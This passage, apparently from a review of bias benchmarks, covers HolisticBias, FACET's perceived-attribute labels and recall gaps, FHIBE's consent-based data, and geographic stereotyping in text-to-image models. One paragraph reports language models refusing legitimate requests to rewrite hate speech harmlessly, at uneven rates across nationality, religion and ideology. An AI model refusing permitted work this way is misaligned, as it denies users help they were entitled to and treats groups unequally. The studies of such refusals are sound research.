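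Most of the other recent studies use only a small part of the dataset. *BiasFilter* (2025), which presents a way to reduce bias while a model is generating text, draws 3,000 prompts from it, limited to age, gender, race and religion. It uses templates that seemed likely to provoke bias, so the results don't show how often bias occurs in ordinary use. *How Does Differential Privacy Affect Social Bias in LLMs?* (2026), which examines a training technique that protects the privacy of people in the data, compares only men with women and Black people with white people. Older tests already covered these groups, so such studies make little use of the breadth that sets HolisticBias apart.

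*Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models* (2026) examines models that refuse when a user asks them to rewrite hate speech in harmless language. It sorts the hate speech by HolisticBias category and calculates a bias ratio, where a value above 1 points to disproportionate refusals. The ratio was above 1 in all nine models for nationality, religion and political ideology. For nationality, it ranged from 1.22 in Llama 3 8B to 1.94 in Mistral 7B. For race and ethnicity, it ranged from 0.86 to 1.32, so a test limited to race would have missed the more consistent pattern on less familiar axes.

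Some researchers also train models on HolisticBias sentences. *RobustDebias* (2026) uses part of the dataset both to fine-tune language models and to test whether the fine-tuning reduced their bias. A model fine-tuned on these templates may do better on similar ones without becoming less biased on other text.

### How FACET labels people

*FACET* (Gustafson, Rolland and colleagues, 2023) describes a set of 31,702 photographs in which annotators labeled 49,551 people. Each person belongs to at least one of 52 classes, mostly occupations and pastimes, such as nurse, gardener and skateboarder. The license allows researchers to test models on FACET but not to train them on its annotations.

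The photographs come from Segment Anything 1 Billion, a large image collection from Meta. The researchers searched the captions and tags of about 6 million images for words related to each class. They avoided using an image classifier for this step because one that overlooked female gardeners would also have left them out of the test. Annotators then discarded roughly 80 percent of the candidates, drew a box around each relevant person and chose the person's class.

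The annotators came from six regions, in countries including Colombia, Egypt, Kenya and the Philippines. They recorded 13 attributes, including perceived gender presentation, age group, skin tone and hair type. They rated skin tone on the ten-tone Monk scale. Three annotators judged each person, and each chose at least two neighboring tones, because lighting changes how skin looks and people see skin tone differently. FACET includes all three sets of answers.

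These labels can misdescribe people. Gustafson and colleagues write that nobody can determine gender from an image alone, so they record whether a person looks more stereotypically male, more stereotypically female or outside the gender binary. They left out race because it can't be read reliably from appearance. They acknowledge that it is better for people to describe themselves, but they were adapting an existing collection of images and had to rely on other people to label them. They also acknowledge that fixed categories risk erasing people who don't fit them.

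Perceived attributes are still informative for some purposes, because a vision model receives only the image. Its output can depend on how someone looks, but not on an identity that isn't visible. However, FACET's labels can't be used to measure how well a model works for transgender people, for example, because the dataset doesn't record who is transgender.

Annotators' stereotypes can also affect the class labels. Someone in scrubs could be a doctor or a nurse, and if annotators choose "nurse" more often for women, a model with the same bias will look accurate. Gustafson and colleagues tried to limit this by allowing a second class for ambiguous cases and training annotators with examples of men and women in every class. But annotators had to match the researchers' answers to pass the training, so any blind spots the researchers had could have carried over to the labels.

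### Gaps in recall

FACET's main measure is recall, the share of true cases that a model finds. The disparity is the recall for one group minus the recall for another:

$$\text{disparity} = \text{recall}(l_1) - \text{recall}(l_2)$$

Suppose a test contains photographs of 200 nurses whom annotators perceived as female and 100 whom they perceived as male. A model identifies 150 of the women and 62 of the men as nurses. Recall is 75 percent for women and 62 percent for men, a disparity of 13 points in favor of women. Equal performance gives a disparity of 0, although the paper's text mistakenly puts the dividing line at 1.

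Unlike precision, recall doesn't change with how common a class is in each group. It also suits tests in which a model looks for people anywhere in a picture, because it doesn't count false detections. If the model mistakes a coat rack for a person, that error can't be assigned to a gender or skin tone.

Gustafson and colleagues tested CLIP, the zero-shot model from Hall's earlier work on gender disparities, on photographs with one labeled person. The table shows some of the largest gaps, in percentage points.

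| Class | Perceived gender with higher recall | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Dancer | Female | 21.7 |
| Retailer | Female | 17.0 |
| Gardener | Male | 16.4 |
| Reporter | Female | 16.0 |
| Craftsman | Male | 13.6 |
| Nurse | Female | 12.9 |
| Laborer | Male | 10.3 |
| Skateboarder | Male | 8.8 |

Several of these gaps match stereotypes, but higher recall for a group doesn't always mean the model recognizes that group better. CLIP also wrongly labeled women as retailers more often than it did men, by 3.8 points. A model that applies a label more freely to one group will find more of the true cases in that group, so part of the 17-point gap probably comes from guessing.

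The smaller gaps may also be due to chance, and the paper's table has no margins of error. FACET includes only 88 skateboarders perceived as female. If a model found 80 percent of them, the margin of error would be about 8 points, nearly as large as the gap. Annotators perceived two-thirds of the people in FACET as more stereotypically male and about a fifth as more stereotypically female, so this problem affects many classes. They labeled only 95 people as outside the gender binary.

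For skin tone, the researchers tested whether models could detect people. A detector draws a box around each person it finds, and the detection counts if this box overlaps enough with the one an annotator drew. The overlap is the area the two boxes share, divided by the total area they cover. The table gives two detectors' recall for the lightest and darkest of the ten tones.

| Detector | Required overlap | Lightest tone | Darkest tone | Gap |
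|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 50% | 98.4% | 96.5% | 1.9 |
| Faster R-CNN | 75% | 85.0% | 80.4% | 4.6 |
| DETR | 50% | 99.0% | 98.2% | 0.8 |
| DETR | 75% | 93.3% | 90.1% | 3.2 |

Both detectors found nearly everyone under the looser standard. The gap between the two skin tones grew under the stricter one, so the main difficulty was locating people with darker skin precisely. DETR did better on both tones and had smaller gaps. About 1,000 people have the darkest tone among their labels, so the 4.6-point gap is unlikely to be chance.

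Differences were larger for some combinations of skin tone and hair type. Among bald people, Faster R-CNN's recall under the stricter standard was 87.8 percent for the three lightest skin tones and 77.5 percent for the three darkest. Among people with dreadlocks, it was 94.8 and 85.7 percent, but FACET has only 296 such people. Among people with straight hair, the detector did slightly better on the darker tones.

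### Consent and Sony's alternative

Meta's *FACET Dataset* (2023) describes the photographs as "privacy protecting", but Gustafson and colleagues do not discuss whether the people pictured agreed to appear in a test of this kind. Users can report objectionable images, which the researchers promise to remove. The annotators could not withdraw their labels later, and nobody told them how Meta would release the data.

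*Ethical Considerations for Responsible Data Curation* (Andrews, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) criticizes image datasets that researchers build by scraping the web without consent, and argues that these datasets also lack the information needed to test fairness properly. The FACET paper cites an earlier version of this work as guidance on ethical data collection. FACET's photographs come from an existing collection, but the argument about missing information still applies because the researchers couldn't ask the people pictured how they identify.

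Sony AI, where Andrews and Zhao worked, later built a dataset that follows this advice, the Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE), presented in *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* (Xiang, Andrews and colleagues, 2025). Participants received detailed information about the project and its risks before they consented, according to Scimex's *New photo dataset aims to help spot AI biases responsibly*. They also described themselves, for instance by choosing the regions their ancestors came from (Xiang and colleagues, 2025, supplement).

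FHIBE has 10,318 images of more than 1,900 people from over 80 countries and territories, according to Biometric Update's *Sony AI releases benchmark testing database for computer vision fairness testing*. FACET has about three times as many images and 25 times as many labeled people. FHIBE is smaller partly because of the expense of getting people's consent. Its team found the work challenging and expensive, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), but when they compared FHIBE with 27 earlier datasets, they found that it set a higher standard for diversity and consent.

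FACET's larger size makes it easier to study narrow groups, such as female gardeners, though it still has too few people in some of them. FHIBE is better suited to questions about identity because the people in its images supplied their own labels. For some tests, researchers still need perceived labels alongside self-reported ones, such as when checking whether a model fails on people who look a certain way.

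## Geographic gaps in generated images

Vision models also make more mistakes on photographs from poorer homes. In *Pinpointing Why Object Recognition Performance Degrades Across Income Levels and Geographies* (2023), Gustafson, Richards, Hall and colleagues found that CLIP's accuracy at naming household objects was 25.7 percent lower for low-income homes than for high-income ones. Unusual textures, partly hidden objects and dark lighting were most strongly associated with the mistakes.

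Text-to-image models, which generate images from a written prompt, may produce pictures of a region that don't resemble what is there. In *DIG In*, Hall, Ross and colleagues (2023) proposed three automatic indicators. The Region Indicator measures the realism and diversity of images for a whole region. The Object-Region Indicator does the same for one object in one region, such as stoves in West Asia. The Object Consistency Indicator measures whether an image shows the object in the prompt.

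To measure realism and diversity, the researchers compared generated images with real photographs from two reference datasets, GeoDE and DollarStreet. For GeoDE, residents of six world regions photographed everyday objects, each filling at least a quarter of the picture. The researchers kept 27 objects, with 180 photographs of each per region, or about 29,000 in all. From DollarStreet, they kept 95 objects in four regions. DollarStreet has more pictures of poor and remote places because its photographers sought them out. The prompts consisted of the object alone ("car"), the object in a region ("car in Africa") or the object in a country ("car in Nigeria").

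### Precision and coverage

A neural network called Inception v3 converts each image into a list of numbers, so that similar images lie close together. The researchers then draw a sphere around each real photograph, just large enough to reach its $k$-th nearest real neighbor. Precision, their measure of realism, is the share of generated images that fall inside at least one sphere. Coverage, their measure of diversity, is the share of spheres that contain at least one generated image:

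$$\text{precision} = \frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g \in G}\mathbf{1}\Big[g \in \bigcup_{r \in R} B(r)\Big], \qquad \text{coverage} = \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{r \in R}\mathbf{1}\big[\exists\, g \in G : g \in B(r)\big]$$

$R$ is the set of real photographs, $G$ is the set of generated images, and $B(r)$ is the sphere around photograph $r$. Precision here differs from the precision used to test classifiers.

Suppose a single number could describe a picture of a car. A region has four real photographs, two of sedans at 1 and 2 and two of SUVs at 8 and 9. With $k = 1$, the sphere around each photograph is an interval extending one unit in both directions, so the four intervals are 0–2, 1–3, 7–9 and 8–10.

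| Invented model | Positions of its images | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draws nearly identical SUVs | 8.2, 8.4, 8.6, 8.8 | 100% | 50% |
| Draws varied cars, some unrealistic | 1.5, 5, 6, 8.5 | 50% | 100% |
| Draws only rusty SUVs in a desert | 12, 12.2, 12.4, 12.6 | 0% | 0% |

The model that repeats one SUV has perfect precision but leaves both sedans uncovered. The desert scenes score zero on both precision and coverage because none of the photographs resemble them.

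To measure consistency, the researchers used CLIPScore, the similarity that CLIP computes between an image and a text. They compared each image with only the object's name, not the region, and reported the 10th-percentile score for each object because failures showed up mainly among the lowest scores.

### Results by region

Hall and her co-authors tested five models in May and June 2023. When the prompt named only an object, precision and coverage were similar across regions. When it also named a region, images of Africa, West Asia and East Asia tended to score lower, measured against GeoDE, than images of Europe and the Americas. Generated images of cars in Africa almost all showed boxy SUVs in rural or desert settings, which are rare in GeoDE. One model drew stoves in West Asia as round basins of burning coal.

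Naming a country instead of a region in the prompt increased coverage for most regions in every model except GLIDE, an older open model from OpenAI. Naming a region lowered consistency in all five models. One commercial model often generated scenery without the object. Low-scoring images of bags from country prompts often showed the country's flag.

Most surprisingly, the newer of two versions of a latent diffusion model (LDM), the type of model behind Stable Diffusion, ranked lower on all three indicators. The newer version, LDM 2.1, was initially trained on about 5 billion images, compared with about 2 billion for LDM 1.5. The researchers suspected that extra training on attractive pictures had made its output less like ordinary photographs. They concluded that improving image quality may have worsened geographic representation.

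Two versions of one model family are weak evidence for a claim about progress in general, and a later version performed better. In December 2024, Hall, Mañas and colleagues repeated the comparison with LDM-3 in *EvalGIM* and found that it had reversed most of the decline. The exception was the diversity of images for Africa, where LDM-3 still had lower coverage than LDM 1.5.

### Asking people in three regions

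The main objection to these indicators is that they rely on a fixed set of photographs and an automatic score instead of what people in a region would recognize. *DIG In* provides good evidence for this objection. With DollarStreet as the reference, naming the region in the prompt improved the scores for Africa instead of lowering them, probably because DollarStreet's poorer homes look more like the models' stereotypes. A model can therefore score well by depicting poverty if the reference dataset includes enough poor homes.

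Hall's next study, *Towards Geographic Inclusion in the Evaluation of Text-to-Image Models* (Hall, Bell and colleagues, 2024), collected more than 65,000 annotations from people. After quality checks, there were 20 annotators in Africa, 17 in Europe and 23 in Southeast Asia. They looked at real photographs from GeoDE and images generated by two models, showing bags, cars, cooking pots, dogs, plates of food and storefronts.

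In one task, annotators saw a single image and chose the regions where similar objects and backgrounds exist. In the other, they saw a reference image and two more images, then chose which of the two had the object more similar to the reference and which they found more appealing. Three annotators, one from each region, judged each item. Afterwards, 23 annotators answered a survey about how they had decided, though the abstract gives the number as 20.

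People in a region were more likely than outsiders to accept real photographs as representative of it. They also accepted plain images, such as a bag without a regional pattern or a car on an ordinary street. Outsiders more often accepted stereotypes, including rural scenes and rudimentary infrastructure for Africa and Southeast Asia, and meat-and-potato meals for Europe. One respondent in Southeast Asia looked for "classy or elegant" places when identifying Europe.

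Annotators also disagreed about objects. Those in Southeast Asia rejected some generated "storefronts" that annotators elsewhere accepted, and those in Africa did the same with some cooking pots. Annotators agreed less about which image was more appealing than about which was more similar.

Two automatic scores matched these judgments poorly. Region-CLIPScore, which compares an image with the name of a region, was 2 to 5 points higher for generated images of Africa and Southeast Asia than for real photographs or generated images of Europe. Those generated images were heavily stereotyped, so a high score may reflect the stereotype. Inception v3 matched people's judgments of similarity significantly worse than two newer networks, CLIP and DINOv2. This is a problem for *DIG In*, which uses Inception v3 to measure both realism and diversity.

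CLIPScore with only the object's name was more reliable. When the score was above a threshold of 0.21 to 0.25, depending on the source of the images, annotators everywhere nearly always saw the object. This supports *DIG In*'s use of the lowest scores.

The study doesn't give researchers a simple replacement for the photographs. Each item had only one annotator per region, so personal taste is hard to separate from regional differences. The regions are also broad, so an annotator in Egypt counted as an insider for a street in South Africa. Some annotators searched for pictures on Google, which may have brought in the same online stereotypes. Hall and colleagues recommend collecting judgments from both insiders and outsiders and comparing them, since images that only outsiders accept are likely to contain stereotypes. They advise against settling disagreements by majority vote.

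### Backgrounds and prompts

*Decomposed evaluations of geographic disparities in text-to-image models* (Sureddy, Padalia and colleagues, 2024), a paper with Hall as last author, evaluates objects and backgrounds separately, because a low score for a whole image doesn't show which of them caused it. Its method, Decomposed-DIG, uses segmentation software to outline the object. A vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a grid of small patches, then ignores patches containing none of the object when assessing the object, and patches containing any of it when assessing the background. The researchers calculate precision and coverage for each.

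Hall and her colleagues applied this method to LDM 1.5, with the GeoDE dataset as the reference. Objects were more realistic than backgrounds, with an average precision of 0.617 compared with 0.481. Backgrounds also differed more by region. Southeast Asia had the highest background coverage, twice that of Africa, which had the lowest. For objects, the best region's coverage was only 1.2 times the worst region's. Africa's low score was calculated with a network other than Inception v3, so the gap isn't just a flaw of Inception v3.

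The separate scores also revealed specific failures. The model rarely placed African objects in front of plain gray buildings or paved streets. It generated no red sedans for Africa, although GeoDE includes photographs of red sedans there, and more than 90 percent of its African cars were dirty and rusty. For Europe, it often placed cooking pots outdoors, against brick walls or on stone.

Sureddy and colleagues suspected that the phrase "bag in Europe" was prompting the model to show Europe, so they tried "European bag" instead. Background coverage in the worst-performing region rose 52 percent, from 0.278 to 0.423, and the average rose 20 percent. Average background precision fell from 0.481 to 0.466, while objects became slightly more realistic.

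The change requires no extra resources or access to the model's code. But part of the gain may come from weakening the regional cue, because plain backgrounds match GeoDE's close-up photographs well. The researchers tested only one model, from 2022, and call the change an early mitigation.

### Guidance during generation

A second remedy changes how the model generates the image. It uses the Vendi Score, which estimates how many different images a set effectively contains:

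$$\text{VS} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i \lambda_i \log \lambda_i\Big)$$

The $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues of a table of similarities between the images, divided by the number of images. Four identical images score 1, four completely different ones score 4, and two pairs of identical images score 2.

A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it step by step. Askari Hemmat, Hall and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Geo-diversity of Generated Images with Contextualized Vendi Score Guidance*, adjusted the direction of some of these steps:

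$$\nabla_x \log p(x_t \mid y) + \alpha\,\nabla_x \text{VS}(\hat{x}, M) - \beta\,\nabla_x \text{VS}(\hat{x}, E)$$

The first term is the model's usual step toward prompt $y$. The second pushes the predicted image $\hat{x}$ away from $M$, the images already generated, and the third pulls it toward $E$, a small set of real photographs. The weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ control the strength of these last two terms. Askari Hemmat and Hall contributed equally as first authors.

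The table shows their results on GeoDE. They measured diversity with recall, the share of real photographs that lie close to generated images, and combined recall and precision into a single score, F1.

| Method | Average precision | Average recall | F1 in the worst region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.413 | 0.337 | 0.322 |
| Guidance without real photographs | 0.349 | 0.470 | 0.356 |
| Guidance with two real photographs | 0.424 | 0.493 | 0.444 |

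Without the real photographs, the images became more diverse but less realistic, and they matched their prompts less well. With them, the F1 score for the worst region rose by 38 percent, which the paper rounds to 40. Africa was the worst region in all three rows. The two photographs and the reference dataset both came from GeoDE, so some of the improvement may reflect its style of photography. The method also requires access to the model's internal steps, which a company selling images through an online service may not provide.

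### Evaluation beyond geography

From late 2024, much of Hall's published work was about testing image generators in general. *EvalGIM*, which lists her first, presents a software library that combines common datasets and measures. One of the library's uses is to check whether models keep the same ranking when the measure or dataset changes.

In Hall and colleagues' test of four latent diffusion models, a model's ranking often depended on the metric and the dataset. LDM-3 had the highest precision but ranked last on every dataset by Fréchet Inception Distance, a popular score that combines realism and diversity. Its coverage was among the best on GeoDE but the lowest on the standard datasets COCO and ImageNet. A developer could make LDM-3 look like the best or the worst of the four by reporting only one of these results.

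Coverage also can't distinguish between a model that is unable to draw something and one that rarely does so unless asked. Teotia, Ross and colleagues (2025), in *DIMCIM*, with Hall as joint last author, measured these separately and without reference photographs. For each image, another model estimates how well it fits each possible attribute, such as a wooden, glass or metal table. The score for attribute $a$ is its average fit minus the average fit of the alternatives:

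$$S(a) = \bar{s}_a - \frac{1}{|A|-1}\sum_{b \neq a}\bar{s}_b$$

Suppose the prompt is "a table in a living room" and the average fits are 0.9 for wood, 0.1 for glass and 0.2 for metal. The scores are 0.75, −0.45 and −0.30. Ignoring the signs, they average 0.5, and the Does-It Metric is 1 minus this average, also 0.5. A perfectly even mix would score 1. The Can-It Metric uses prompts that name an attribute. If a request for a glass table gives fits of 0.8 for glass, 0.2 for wood and 0.1 for metal, its score is 0.65.

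The researchers tested four models on 30 everyday objects, leaving out people. The table gives the scores in the version of August 2025.

| Model | Parameters | Does-It | Can-It |
|---|---|---|---|
| LDM 2.1 | 1.5 billion | 0.815 | 0.299 |
| Flow-Int, a proprietary model | 1.9 billion | 0.802 | 0.315 |
| LDM 3.5L | 8.1 billion | 0.799 | 0.374 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 12 billion | 0.785 | 0.326 |

Teotia and colleagues describe a trade-off: larger models produce less varied images by default but are better at drawing what users request. The pattern holds for models with up to 8.1 billion parameters, but the largest model has a lower Can-It score than the next largest. The models also differ in training and design, so size may not be the cause.

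An experiment on Flow-Int alone gives better evidence. The model's guidance scale sets how strongly the prompt steers the image. Raising it from 2.0 to 7.5 lowered Does-It from 0.839 to 0.802 and raised Can-It from 0.261 to 0.315. In another version of Flow-Int, attributes in the training images and generated images correlated at 0.85, which suggests that much of the default bias comes from the training data.

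The Does-It Metric does not use reference photographs, but the drawback is that it treats an even mix as ideal. A model that generated military airplanes as often as passenger airplanes would score better than one that matched their real proportions.

AI models now do more of the evaluation. In *Multi-Modal Language Models as Text-to-Image Model Evaluators* (2025), Chen, Ross and colleagues, including Hall, used a language model that can process images to write the test prompts and score the results. This method ranked image generators in the same order as existing benchmarks with one-eightieth of the prompts.

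*Multimodal RewardBench 2*, first posted in December 2025, tests such judges on text-to-image generation, image editing, mixed text and images, and reasoning with images. Each task has 1,000 pairs of responses, and experts chose the better one in each pair. In the January 2026 version, Hu and colleagues report that Gemini 3 Pro's choices matched the experts' 75 to 80 percent of the time, GPT-4o's 59 percent, and humans' more than 90 percent. Newer models have since replaced both models. The benchmark keeps only pairs on which experts strongly agreed, so it isn't suited to finding regional differences in taste like those in Hall's 2024 study.

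The January 2026 video paper by Yuan and colleagues is about physics, not bias. Generated videos often show impossible motion, so the researchers use a world model, which predicts how a scene will develop, to steer generation toward more plausible results. Like Vendi Score guidance, this works during generation and doesn't require retraining the video model.

### Diversity in newer image models

*GeoDiv* (Basu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) still found too little variety in 160,000 generated images of 10 objects in 16 countries. The images came from FLUX.1-dev and three versions of Stable Diffusion. *GeoDiv* evaluated them with Gemini 2.5 Flash instead of comparing them with photographs. Gemini answered questions about each image, such as what kind of road it shows, and rated how wealthy and well maintained the scene looks. Its answers about objects and backgrounds matched human annotators'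 answers 86 percent of the time.

They measured how evenly the answers were spread, on a scale from 0 to 1:

$$\text{diversity} = \frac{e^{H} - 1}{|A| - 1}$$

$H$ is the entropy of the answers and $|A|$ is the number of possible answers. With two possible answers, an even split scores 1 and a 99-to-1 split scores about 0.06.

Images of India, Nigeria and Colombia consistently looked poorer and more worn than those of the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan. Across the models, 77 percent of car images for Nigeria showed dirt or gravel roads, while 85 percent of those for the United States showed paved ones. In Stable Diffusion 3.5's images, 99 percent of Egyptian houses were made of stone. FLUX.1-dev produced wealthier, better-kept scenes but with less visual variety, which fits its low Does-It score.

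All four of those models date from 2024 or earlier. In *T-DIG* (October 2026), Khanuja, Gandikota and colleagues worked with newer ones, including GPT Image 2 and Gemini 3.1 Flash Image. They write that developers usually optimize for the quality of single images, which reduces variety across several. To increase variety, they use a language model to rewrite the prompt so that the images differ in whatever way the user asks, such as by dog breed or camera angle. On four models with public weights, this raised the requested kind of variety to an average of 2.3 times the usual level. On GPT Image 2, it increased variety about 40 percent more than asking GPT-5.5 to write varied prompts. The tests cover variety in general, not differences between regions, so they don't show whether newer models have closed the gaps that *GeoDiv* found.

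Developers can also train for variety directly. In *Multi-Axis Max@K Reinforcement Learning for Representative Diversity in Text-to-Image Generation*, Onoda, Parmas and colleagues (2026) rewarded a model for the best example of each target category in a group of images, so different images could receive credit for different categories. With seven color categories, this raised Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium's coverage score from 0.236 to 0.370. Developers still have to choose the categories in advance, which would be harder for houses in Nigeria than for colors.
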